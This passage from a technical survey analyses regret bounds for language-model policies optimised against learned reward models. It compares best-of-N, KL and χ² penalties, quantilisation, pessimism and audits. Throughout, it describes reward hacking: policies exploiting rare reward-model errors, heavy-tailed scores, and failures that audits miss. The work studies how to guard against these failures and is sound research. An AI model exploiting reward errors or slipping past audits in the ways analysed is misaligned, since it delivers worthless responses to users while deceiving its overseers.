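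*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with an earlier bound that has a less demanding condition. Its constant depends only on how well a distribution supplied to the algorithm matches the states that the optimal policy visits. Someone who knows the domain might be able to supply such a distribution. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) defines the constant as the smallest C for which the optimal policy's occupancy measure is at most C times the supplied distribution in every state, which makes it a C∞ for the comparator alone. The chosen policy needs no coefficient of its own because the algorithm keeps collecting data with its current policy, which a developer with a fixed set of labels can't do.

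### Covering features instead of outcomes

Ratios of probabilities allow for errors of any shape, including one confined to a single response. If a reward model can be wrong only in certain ways, the data need to reveal only those errors. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) builds this into its definition of concentrability. It considers every function that the learner might fit, and takes the largest factor by which the mean-squared error could grow in moving from the data to the policy. The errors there are in predicted long-run value, but the same definition works for rewards:

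C_F = max over f in F of E_π[(f − U)²] / E_μ[(f − U)²],

where F is the set of reward functions that the model can represent. C_F can never exceed C∞, and it can be finite when C∞ is infinite.

If the true reward and the learned reward are both weighted sums of the same known features, the error is too. Suppose the error is proportional to t, the share of a reply that consists of reassurance, and let ε_rms be the root-mean-square error on the training data. If the root-mean-square of t is 0.2 in training and the policy sends a reply with t = 1, the error on that reply is five times ε_rms, or 0.1 when ε_rms is 0.02. This calculation doesn't require any reply in the training data to resemble the policy's reply.

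For several features, let m_π be the average feature vector under policy π, and let Σ be the training average of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose. If Σ is invertible, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε_rms · √(m_πᵀ Σ⁻¹ m_π).

For regret, the difference between the two policies' average features replaces m_π. The multiplier is large when the policies differ along a direction where the training data hardly vary. It does not depend directly on the number of possible responses.

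In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, the multiplier for a₁ against a₄ is 1,000 after a million comparisons. Multiplying the weighted error of 0.00236 by 1,000 gives 2.36, and subtracting a₁'s lead of 1.36 in the learned reward leaves a regret of 1.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that welfare is linear in the features. In the earlier example where reassurance helps only up to a point, the training error is zero, so the formula would also give zero error for a reply with t = 1, but the actual error is 1.8.

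Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use feature coverage to study how well a policy trained on n prompts does on new ones. They argue that the usual coverage conditions for recovering the reward's parameters rarely hold when there are many features. Their analysis has two cases:

- If the features of the policy's responses vary in every direction, averaged over prompts, then enough training prompts make the true parameters the only solution that training can settle on. The number required grows with the number of features and with the inverse square of the smallest variance.
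- If the training prompts leave some directions uncovered, the true parameters may be impossible to identify. Li and colleagues assume instead that the part of any response's features lying outside the covered directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They prove that the loss relative to the best policy then shrinks roughly as 1/√n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of features.

The constant in the second result still grows, weakening the bound, when the data vary far less in some covered directions than in others. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the loss fell at the predicted 1/√n rate.

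Li and colleagues assume that training uses the true reward, and measure the loss on an objective that includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their bound therefore covers the welfare lost by training on too few prompts. A system trained on a learned reward would also lose welfare because of that reward's errors, which would need a separate bound.

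## Limiting optimisation so that a guarantee survives

The regret bound for a greedy policy includes a coverage coefficient for the comparator and another for the chosen policy. The data fix the comparator's coefficient, but a developer can keep the chosen policy's coefficient small by limiting how far the optimiser moves from the reference policy. Most of the resulting guarantees hold only against comparators that are also fairly close to the reference policy. Below, ε_rms and ē are the root-mean-square and mean absolute errors of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses.

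### Sending the best of N drafts

In the ibuprofen example, the assistant drafted three responses and sent the one with the highest score. Best-of-N does the same with N drafts from the reference policy. The assistant can send a response only if it is among the drafts, and the probability of that is at most N times the response's probability under the reference policy. So C∞ and C are both at most N, and the reward model's score for the sent response is too high by at most √N · ε_rms on average.

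Limiting optimisation protects against rare errors. If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in the overrated set S, an assistant that picks the best of 100 drafts sends a response from S about once in 10,000 prompts. With a million drafts, it does so 63% of the time.

A small number of drafts may include nothing good, however. Suppose the comparator makes no response more than C∞ times as likely as the reference policy does. Imagine marking each draft y at random, with probability π*(y) / (C∞ · π_ref(y)). Each draft then has a 1/C∞ chance of a mark, and the marked drafts follow the comparator's distribution. If at least one draft has a mark, the assistant sends a response that scores at least as high as one from the comparator. Allowing for the errors on both responses gives

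regret ≤ (1 − 1/C∞)^N + (√C∞ + √N) · ε_rms.

With C∞ = 10 and ε_rms = 0.02, the bound is 0.48 for 10 drafts, 0.20 for 40 and 0.46 for 400. If the number of drafts is set to about C∞ · log(1/ε_rms), which is 39 here, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε_rms apart from a logarithmic factor, as the coverage lower bound does. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem on best-of-N uses the average ratio C, which can be far smaller than C∞. On a welfare scale from 0 to 1, once N exceeds a constant times C · log(1/ε_rms),

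regret ≤ constant × [ C · log(1/ε_rms)/N + √N · ε_rms ].

The theorem leaves the constants unspecified. Setting them to one shows how the bound changes with N, here for C = 10 and ε_rms = 0.02.

| Drafts N | Loss from too few drafts | Loss from overrated drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 250 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
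| 2,500 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

As the number of drafts N grows, the loss from having too few drafts falls quickly at first, while the loss from overrated drafts keeps rising. The bound on their total is lowest near 250 drafts, and by 2,500 it no longer rules out losing everything. Even at the best N, the bound shrinks only in proportion to the reward model's error ε_rms raised to the power 2/3. Reducing that error eightfold therefore reduces the bound about fourfold, whereas the coverage lower bound falls eightfold.

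A better proof could not remove this weakness, because Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with good coverage in which best-of-N loses about ε_rms^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the loss can grow with √N. To see how extra drafts can do harm, suppose 99% of responses are worth 0.70 and score 0.70, and the other 1% are worth 0.51 and score 0.71, so that ε_rms is 0.02. An assistant that writes one draft and sends it loses 0.002 on average. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts is an overrated one 63% of the time, so the average loss is 0.12, about 60 times as large.

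A larger N makes it more likely that at least one draft is good, but also that the selected draft is one the reward model overrates. The best N depends on C and ε_rms for the particular prompt, which developers rarely know.

Best-of-N does better when answers are either right or wrong. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a comparator that draws only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, has C = C∞ = 10. The stronger bound then applies, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why best-of-N did about as well as their own method on several tests.

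#### If the error is bounded everywhere

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, reach a bound that stays finite as N grows. They use the sup-norm error ε instead of ε_rms:

regret ≤ ε(√C_Û + √C_U) + 2√(½ · log(1 + (C_Û − 1)/N)).

C_Û is one divided by the reference policy's probability of producing a top-scoring response, and C_U is one divided by its probability of producing a truly best response. The result is compatible with the lower bounds of Huang and colleagues, whose examples keep ε_rms fixed while the largest error grows with N.

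With a sup-norm error, though, the one-step proof gives a tighter bound. If the drafts include a best response, the assistant loses at most 2ε. If each draft has probability b of being a best response, the chance that none is one is (1 − b)^N, so

regret ≤ 2ε + (1 − b)^N.

With ε = 0.05, b = 0.1 and 40 drafts, this is 0.115. The bound of Aminian and colleagues is 0.95 when both of its coefficients are 10. It cannot fall below 2ε, because neither coefficient can be less than 1. For a language model it may be enormous, because the top-scoring text is usually very rare under the reference policy.

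Their analysis is more useful for *soft* best-of-N, which picks one of the N drafts at random with probability proportional to e^(Û/β). A higher temperature β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. With 100 drafts and β = 1, the KL divergence is at most 0.98, compared with a limit of log 100 = 4.6 for ordinary best-of-N. The regret bound replaces ε with an error measure between ε_rms and ε, and adds a term β · log C_U for the randomisation. Under some conditions, this bound is smaller than the one for ordinary best-of-N.

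### Penalising KL divergence

When developers train a policy instead of filtering its drafts, they usually maximise

V̂(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

Pinsker's inequality turns the KL divergence into a limit on how much probability the policy has moved. It states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). Let R be the largest error minus the smallest. Moving a share of probability can change the average error by at most R times that share, so

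V(π) − V(π_ref) ≥ V̂(π) − V̂(π_ref) − R · √(KL/2).

For example, if R is 0.4 and the KL divergence is 0.02, a policy whose predicted value rises by 0.08 must have a true value at least 0.04 above that of the reference policy. This is a guarantee of improvement over the reference policy. To get a regret bound, apply the same step to a comparator with KL divergence K*, and use the fact that the chosen policy maximises the penalised objective. This gives

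regret ≤ R · √(K*/2) + β · K* + R²/(8β).

The best choice of β reduces the right-hand side to R · √(2K*). But even an unrestrained optimiser has a regret of at most R, since regret cannot exceed the error on the chosen response minus the error on the best one. The KL bound is therefore tighter only when K* is below 0.5. That is a very small divergence, because even choosing the best of four drafts can produce a divergence of 0.64 from the reference policy.

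The bound depends on the range of the errors, so a low average error in training does not tighten it. KL divergence combines poorly with average error because it grows slowly as probability ratios become very large. Suppose a policy raises the probability of the overrated set S to 10% and keeps all other proportions unchanged.

| Probability of S under the reference policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
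|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.06 | about 10,000 |
| One in a trillion | 2.44 | about 10 billion |

Suppose also that the reward model is wrong by 1 on S and right elsewhere. If S has a probability of one in a million, ε_rms is 0.001, and a policy with a KL divergence of 1.06 can send worthless responses 10% of the time. If ε_rms were a thousand times smaller, a policy with the same divergence could still send them 4.5% of the time.

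#### Heavy-tailed errors

If the errors have no upper limit, R is infinite and the Pinsker bound gives no guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can then fail completely. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. The paper proves that if the scores of responses from the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

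The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, however high the threshold. For example, if a response originally scores above t with probability 1/t³ and c is 10, the proof raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average score.

| Threshold t | Probability of a higher score, before | After | KL divergence |
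|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the bottom row, the policy behaves differently from the reference policy only once in 100,000 responses. On a welfare scale from 0 to 1, their true values can differ by at most 0.00001, yet the policy's average score is higher by more than 10. With normally distributed scores, the same method would require more divergence as t rose, because extreme scores would be far rarer under the reference policy.

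The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow without limit if β is fixed, which could still produce real gains. They are more concerned about developers who cap the divergence or adjust β to keep it near a target. To raise its score further within a cap, a policy would have to exploit the reward model's errors more severely and compensate by exploiting them less often or lowering the quality of its other responses. Once the average score is large, lowering quality reduces it much less than exploiting errors less often does.

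Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes welfare grow without limit if error and welfare are independent and both light-tailed, and welfare has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. The set S violates independence because its responses have an error of 1 and a welfare of 0, while all other responses have no error and higher welfare.

Clipping scores to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but S would still have the highest score, and clipping can hide real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. If the developer clips its reward, the agent gets no extra reward for increasing gains or reducing losses that fall outside the range. The scores of the reward models they examined appeared mostly light-tailed, so they present the theorem mainly as a warning about future reward models.

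### Penalising χ² divergence

A χ² penalty responds to large ratios in the same way that the coverage bound does. From that bound, a policy's true value is at least

L(π) = V̂(π) − ε_rms · √C_π, where C_π = 1 + χ².

Suppose the developer maximises this guaranteed value instead of the predicted value. For any comparator π*,

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2ε_rms · √C_π*.

Regret is therefore at most 2√C_π* · ε_rms, so the only coverage that matters is the comparator's. In the earlier example, ε_rms was 0.02, the comparator's coefficient was 25 and the greedy policy's was 400, which gave a regret bound of 0.5. Maximising L lowers the bound to 0.2. This new bound is within a factor of eight of the coverage lower bound, so no other method can improve on it by more than that factor.

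It is simpler to subtract a multiple of χ² itself and maximise V̂(π) − (β/2)χ². The same reasoning then gives

regret ≤ √C_π* · ε_rms + β · C_π*/2 + ε_rms²/(2β).

The best β is ε_rms/√C_π*, which restores the bound of 2√C_π* · ε_rms. A poor guess at the coefficient C_π* loosens the bound only slightly. With ε_rms = 0.02 and a true coefficient of 10, the bound is 0.126, and it rises to 0.142 if the developer sets β as though the coefficient were 40.

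The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, (Û(y) − λ)/β},

where λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability ratio rises in a straight line with its score and never exceeds 1 + 1/β, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Suppose again that S has a probability of one in a million and a score of 1, while everything else scores 0.5. At β = 0.03 the KL-penalised policy draws 95% of its responses from S, and the χ²-penalised policy draws 0.002%. The two penalties measure divergence on different scales, but even at β = 0.0001 the χ²-penalised policy draws only 0.5% from S.

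#### Applying the penalty without retraining

Huang and colleagues give an algorithm, called InferenceTimePessimism, that applies this penalty while the assistant is answering:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max{0, (Û − λ)/β} over these drafts equals 1.
3. Go through a second set of N drafts. Accept each with probability proportional to max{0, (Û − λ)/β}, and send the first one accepted.
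4. If the algorithm accepts none of them, draw one more response and send that.

Suppose the drafts in the ibuprofen example contain A, B and C equally often, with scores of 0.75, 0.77 and 0.33, and β is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.61. A exceeds it by 0.14 and B by 0.16, so the assistant sends A 47% of the time and B 53% of the time. It never sends C, which scores below the threshold.

The number of drafts needed is about 1/β times a logarithmic factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N increases. The actual loss may rise if it was below the bound, but it cannot exceed the bound. Best-of-N lacks this guarantee because N also determines how far its policy moves from the reference policy.

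The same procedure needs far more drafts with a KL penalty, roughly e^(1/β), because the ratios are exponential. At β = 0.05 this is about 485 million, compared with about 20 for χ² before the logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues also report an earlier proof that a KL-penalised policy can fail to meet the χ² guarantee for every choice of β.

The more accurate the reward model, the more drafts an assistant needs to benefit fully from it. Huang and colleagues prove that when the number of drafts N is below about 1/ε_rms, any method can lose about 1/N, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If ε_rms is 0.001, an assistant that draws only 100 drafts may lose 0.01 simply because it drew too few.

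### Correlated rewards and longer tasks

A developer may be able to estimate how closely the learned reward tracks welfare on the reference policy's behaviour, even without a common scale for the two. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines an *r-correlated proxy* as a learned reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The definition allows errors of any size elsewhere.

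Their guarantee follows from splitting the learned reward into two parts. Let u and û be the true and learned rewards after subtracting each one's average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation. Then

û = r · u + √(1 − r²) · z,

where z has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with u. Switching from the reference policy to π changes the average of z by at most √χ². Writing g for the gain in learned reward, in standard deviations, and rearranging gives

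gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

also in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 2 and χ² = 5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.82 standard deviations. With χ² = 16 the bound is −0.5, so the policy might be worse than the reference policy.

This guarantee concerns improvement over the reference policy. If the reference policy usually gives poor medical advice, a trained policy can satisfy the bound and still have high regret. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same baseline to define reward hacking, which occurs when optimising a correlated proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

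Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead work out the worst true reward that has the stated correlation. Under that reward, the gain is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For the example with χ² = 5, this gives 1.0 instead of 0.82. But both formulas are positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the newer bound guarantees a larger gain without certifying any more policies as better than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues also note that a correlation under the reference policy does not limit the reward of states and actions that policy never visits, so their theorem covers only policies that avoid them.

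For responses to a single prompt, a positive correlation always allows some improvement. Multiplying each response's probability by 1 + t · û, with t small enough to keep every probability positive, raises true reward by exactly r · t standard deviations. In longer tasks, a policy can't set the frequency of each state independently, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

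Longer tasks also affect which distributions the penalty should compare. The usual KL penalty compares two policies' actions in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin controller that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this change because they include the glucose levels the patient reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee improvement in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they can differ in a long conversation.

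### Choosing at random among high-scoring options

*Quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Taylor (2016), chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. Everitt and colleagues prove a regret bound for an agent that can reach any state and stay there. They assume that the observed reward is wrong in at most a share c of states. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of states have a true reward below δ.

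The agent picks uniformly among the states whose observed reward is at least δ. In the worst case:

- At least a share 1 − δ of all states qualify. Wrong states make up at most c/(1 − δ) of those that do, and may be worth 0.
- Each of the others is worth at least δ.

The agent's average reward is therefore at least δ · (1 − c/(1 − δ)). If the reward model underrates some good states, they may fail to qualify, but fewer of the qualifying states can then be wrong, so the bound still holds. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which gives

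regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)².

If the observed reward is wrong in 1% of states, the threshold is 0.9. At least 10% of states then qualify, and the observed reward is wrong in at most a tenth of those, so the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and regret is at most 0.19. If it is wrong in 0.1% of states, regret is at most about 0.06. In either case, an agent that maximises observed reward could lose almost all the true reward.

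Randomising helps because reward errors tend to occur in the states an optimiser would choose. If the states with incorrect rewards were distributed independently of their scores, choosing at random would gain nothing. Everitt and colleagues compare this to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling protects the algorithm from someone who deliberately supplies a slow list.

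Language models need a version that does not assume good responses are plentiful. Let the assistant sample from the reference policy, restricted to the top-scoring share q of its responses. This makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as before, and no policy within that limit has a higher predicted value. Against any comparator within the same limit, the two probability ratios for a response differ by at most 1/q, so

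regret ≤ ē/q.

If ē is 0.0001 and the assistant samples from the top 1%, its regret against these comparators is at most 0.01. This guarantee has explicit constants and uses an average error that a developer might be able to estimate. A smaller q allows stronger comparators but weakens the bound. It may also fail to improve welfare. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of welfare, raising the score threshold eventually brings average welfare back to the reference policy's level.

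Only some kinds of randomness give this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice between many actions, where one leads to a good state with a correct score just below 1 and all the others lead to a worthless state with a score of 1. Softmax, which favours high scores exponentially, nearly always ends up in the worthless state, because so many actions lead there. So does a policy that usually takes the highest-scoring action and occasionally a random one. An agent that chooses at random between the two states loses only about half the available reward. Sampling among high-scoring policies has the same weakness, since they may all get their reward from one wrongly scored state. The more general quantiliser therefore samples from policies that get their reward in different states.

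### Pessimism where data are thin

Pessimism requires a valid lower estimate for each response instead of the reference policy that the methods so far require. As in the one-step case, choosing the response with the highest lower estimate limits regret to twice the uncertainty about the best response. The comparator can therefore be the true optimum, although the bound is useful only if the data cover that optimum.

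In the four-action example from Zhu and colleagues, the greedy policy failed because a single misleading comparison determined θ₁, the parameter that separates the bad actions a₁ and a₂ from the good ones. A pessimistic policy instead considers all parameter vectors close enough to the fitted one and scores each action by its lowest reward among them.

Let Σ be the average, over the comparisons, of each feature difference multiplied by its own transpose. The maximum-likelihood theorem limits the data-weighted error to a multiple of 1/√n. Suppose the developer allows an error of up to 5/√n. The lower estimate for an action with features φ is then

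fitted reward − (5/√n) · √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ),

where the calculation leaves out the third feature, which is always zero. The square root is about √n for a₁ and a₂, since only one comparison in n involves θ₁. It is about 1 for a₄ and 0 for a₃. With n = 10,000, the results after the misleading label are as follows.

| Action | True reward | Fitted reward | Allowance for error | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
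| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | −1.0 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The pessimistic policy chooses a₄, the best action. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ shrink the allowance for a₄ but leave the allowances for a₁ and a₂ at about 5, because still only one comparison tests θ₁. With only 1,000 comparisons, the allowance for a₄ would be 0.16 and its lower estimate would be negative. The policy would then choose a₃ and lose 0.1, far less than the greedy policy's loss of at least 1. More generally, Zhu and colleagues prove that under suitable coverage the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

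The repair works only if the allowance is large enough. An allowance of 1/√n would leave a₁ with a lower estimate of 0.46, and the policy would still choose it. The formula also assumes that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they do not, as in the example from Kim and colleagues, a penalty for sparse data can steer the policy away from the best action.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularisation of the kind used to train InstructGPT can provide this pessimism. A χ² penalty does so because the quantity L(π) is a lower estimate of a policy's true value. A KL penalty has no comparable link to average error, so it offers much less protection against rare mistakes.

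### What caution costs

A high score for an unusual response may be an error, or it may reflect a real improvement that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose the reference policy produces a response from the set S with a probability of one in a million. Each response in S scores 1, while every other response scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. The responses in S might be worth 0 because they falsely claim a doctor's approval, or they might be worth 1, perhaps because they mention a safer drug.

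| Method | Share of responses from S | Regret if S is worth 0 | Regret if S is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the highest scorer | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Best of 100, or a random draw from the top 1% | 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.49995 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.03 | 0.002% | 0.00001 | 0.49999 |

In every row, the regret in the two cases adds up to 0.5. A cautious method avoids nearly all the harm in one case by giving up nearly all the benefit in the other. Its guarantee holds in both cases because the guarantee covers only comparators that also rarely send responses from S. The method's regret against a policy that always sends those responses is almost 0.5 if they really are better.

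How much improvement a developer gives up depends on how good the reference policy already is. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, the best penalised policy achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in their pandemic simulation it achieved only about a fifth.

Human labels on responses from S would show which case applies, and a developer can collect them by moving the reference policy in stages. Suppose each stage uses best-of-10, and its output policy becomes the next stage's reference policy. The probability of S then rises from one in a million to about one in 100,000 after the first stage, one in 10,000 after the second and one in 1,000 after the third. If people label 10,000 responses after each stage, they will probably see none from S at first, then about one, then about ten. The developer can then correct the reward model while only about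 one response in 1,000 comes from S, provided the labellers can tell whether those responses are good.

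## What measurements can show about reward-model error

Every regret bound takes some measure of reward-model error as an input, which the developer has to estimate. Sampling may turn up a grossly overrated response, which is enough to show that the reward model is badly wrong, but it cannot prove that no such response exists. Labelling the optimised policy's outputs is far more informative, though it does not show how much better another policy would have done.

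### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer draws n responses from the training source, establishes the true welfare of each, and finds no bad responses, meaning none with an error above 0.05. If the source produces bad responses with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. With n = 10,000, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of the source's responses are bad. If the test had found one bad response, the 95% upper limit on p would be about 4.7/n.

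This limits how common large errors are, but not how large they can be. The sup-norm error could still be 1.

If a policy makes no response more than C∞ times as likely as the source does, it will give a bad response at most 3C∞/n of the time.

| Labels, with no bad response found | Training source | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 | Policy that raises some probabilities 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
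| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% | no limit |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | no limit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 3% |

For best-of-10, a clean test on 10,000 responses implies that the reward model overrates what the assistant sends by at most 0.05 + 0.003 on average. For the policy in the last column, the bound on the probability is 3C∞/n = 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

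The average error has the same problem. Even if the reward model were exactly right on all 10,000 responses, its root-mean-square error could be as high as √0.0003, or about 0.017. For a policy with a coverage coefficient of 400, that is multiplied by √400 = 20, to about 0.35.

Developers can also search for responses that the reward model overrates. Finding one gives a lower limit on ε, but finding none doesn't give an upper limit, because the optimiser may search differently or for longer.

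### Auditing the policy's own outputs

Labels on the optimised policy's own responses need no correction for distribution shift. If welfare lies between 0 and 1, the average over m labelled responses overstates the policy's true value by more than √(1.5/m) at most 5% of the time. This margin is 0.04 for 1,000 labels and 0.012 for 10,000. The developer can compute the predicted value from as many unlabelled responses as they like, so they can also use the same labels to estimate the value error.

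A developer can estimate the new policy's value from old labels by reweighting the training responses by their probability ratios, but n reweighted labels are only about as informative as n/C fresh ones. With C = 400, 10,000 old labels are equivalent to about 25 fresh ones.

An audit also gives an upper limit on regret, because no policy can have a value above 1. If 1,000 labels average 0.90, regret is at most 0.14 with 95% confidence. The limit is usually loose. An assistant that always sends the reassuring ibuprofen response, B, has a true value of 0.72, so no audit could bring the limit below 0.28. Its actual regret is 0.08, but to calculate that, the auditor would have to know that the best available response has a true value of only 0.80.

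An audit of m outputs can also miss failures rarer than about 3 in m, and its results no longer apply once training continues or users start asking different questions. Choosing among audited policies brings back the optimizer's curse. Suppose 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) are equally good, and welfare varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 labels for each checkpoint, the one with the best average will look about 0.018 better than it is. Labelling a fresh sample from the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

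### Comparing with a known policy

A developer can also compare the system with a known policy, such as the reference policy or the version now in use. The system and the known policy answer the same prompts, and labellers assess both answers. If the difference in welfare has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.012.

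Liu and colleagues can guarantee only a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy, whereas a labelled comparison estimates the size of that improvement, to the extent that the labels are correct.

If the known policy is better by 0.05, and the system could have followed it, regret is at least 0.05. If the system is better by 0.05, the comparison gives no upper limit on regret, because a third policy might be better than both.

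Counting which response labellers prefer is easier than assessing welfare, but it can make the worse policy look better. Suppose a new policy raises welfare by 0.02 on the 60% of prompts where labellers prefer its response, and lowers it by 0.10 on the other 40%. Labellers prefer the new policy on most prompts, but it lowers average welfare by 0.028.

### Estimating how far the policy has moved

The coverage bounds also need probability ratios. A developer with access to two language models can compute the probability that each assigns to a text, and can estimate C by averaging the ratio over the new policy's outputs. This estimate can be far too low when C depends on rare responses. The policy described earlier has a C of about 101, almost entirely because of one response that it sends 1% of the time. A sample of 100 outputs omits that response 37% of the time, and the estimate is then about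 1.

KL divergence is easier to estimate because it uses the logarithm of the ratio. Wang and colleagues define z as the logarithm of the reference policy's probability minus that of the current policy's, and average e^z − z − 1 over sampled outputs. Every term is at least zero, and the average varies less than the average of the raw logarithms. But C can be enormous even when KL divergence is small, so this estimate doesn't provide the value of C required for the bound. Best-of-N avoids this problem because its ratios never exceed N.

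The denominator may also be unavailable. If people or another company's model wrote the labelled responses, the developer can't compute how likely that source was to produce a given text. In longer tasks, the ratio compares how often two policies reach each state, which the developer has to estimate from recorded episodes. Liu and colleagues find that the robustness of their method depends heavily on accurate estimates of these frequencies. Even with exact ratios, the developer would know only how much a given reward-model error could matter, not how large the error is.

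### Relabelling as the policy moves

Moving the reference policy in stages, as with repeated best-of-10, also reduces the number of labels needed for a sampling guarantee. Each stage makes any given response at most ten times as likely as it was in the stage before. If an audit of 10,000 outputs from the current policy finds no bad response, the developer knows before deploying the next policy that it will produce one at most 0.3% of the time. Four such stages can raise a probability 10,000-fold with 40,000 labels, while getting the same assurance in one jump from the original reference policy would take about 10 million.

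The 95% confidence applies to each stage separately, so over four stages it falls to about 81% if the audits are independent. The audit labels must also be kept out of the data used to refit the reward model. Otherwise the refitted model will look accurate on the responses it has learned, and its new errors will appear only in the next round. If labellers make the same mistake consistently, it will remain after every round.

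### Experiments with a stand-in for people

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

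The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

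Noise alone would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with a quarter of the gold reward's variance. Each extra unit of learned reward then brings 0.8 units of gold reward on average, however far the optimiser goes, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the learned reward but never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy leaving the distribution on which the reward model was accurate, which is the failure that a low average error cannot rule out.

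More training data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold reward attainable at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar change in gold reward, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit another.

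The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of what relabelling gains. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and each starts with a fresh reward model that has the same α and β, the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The extra gain is βd log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This is a calculation without experimental support, and it must fail for large k because the formula does not hold at very short distances. Gao and colleagues also caution that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the fitted laws may not hold for policies that can.

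#### How much the amount of data matters

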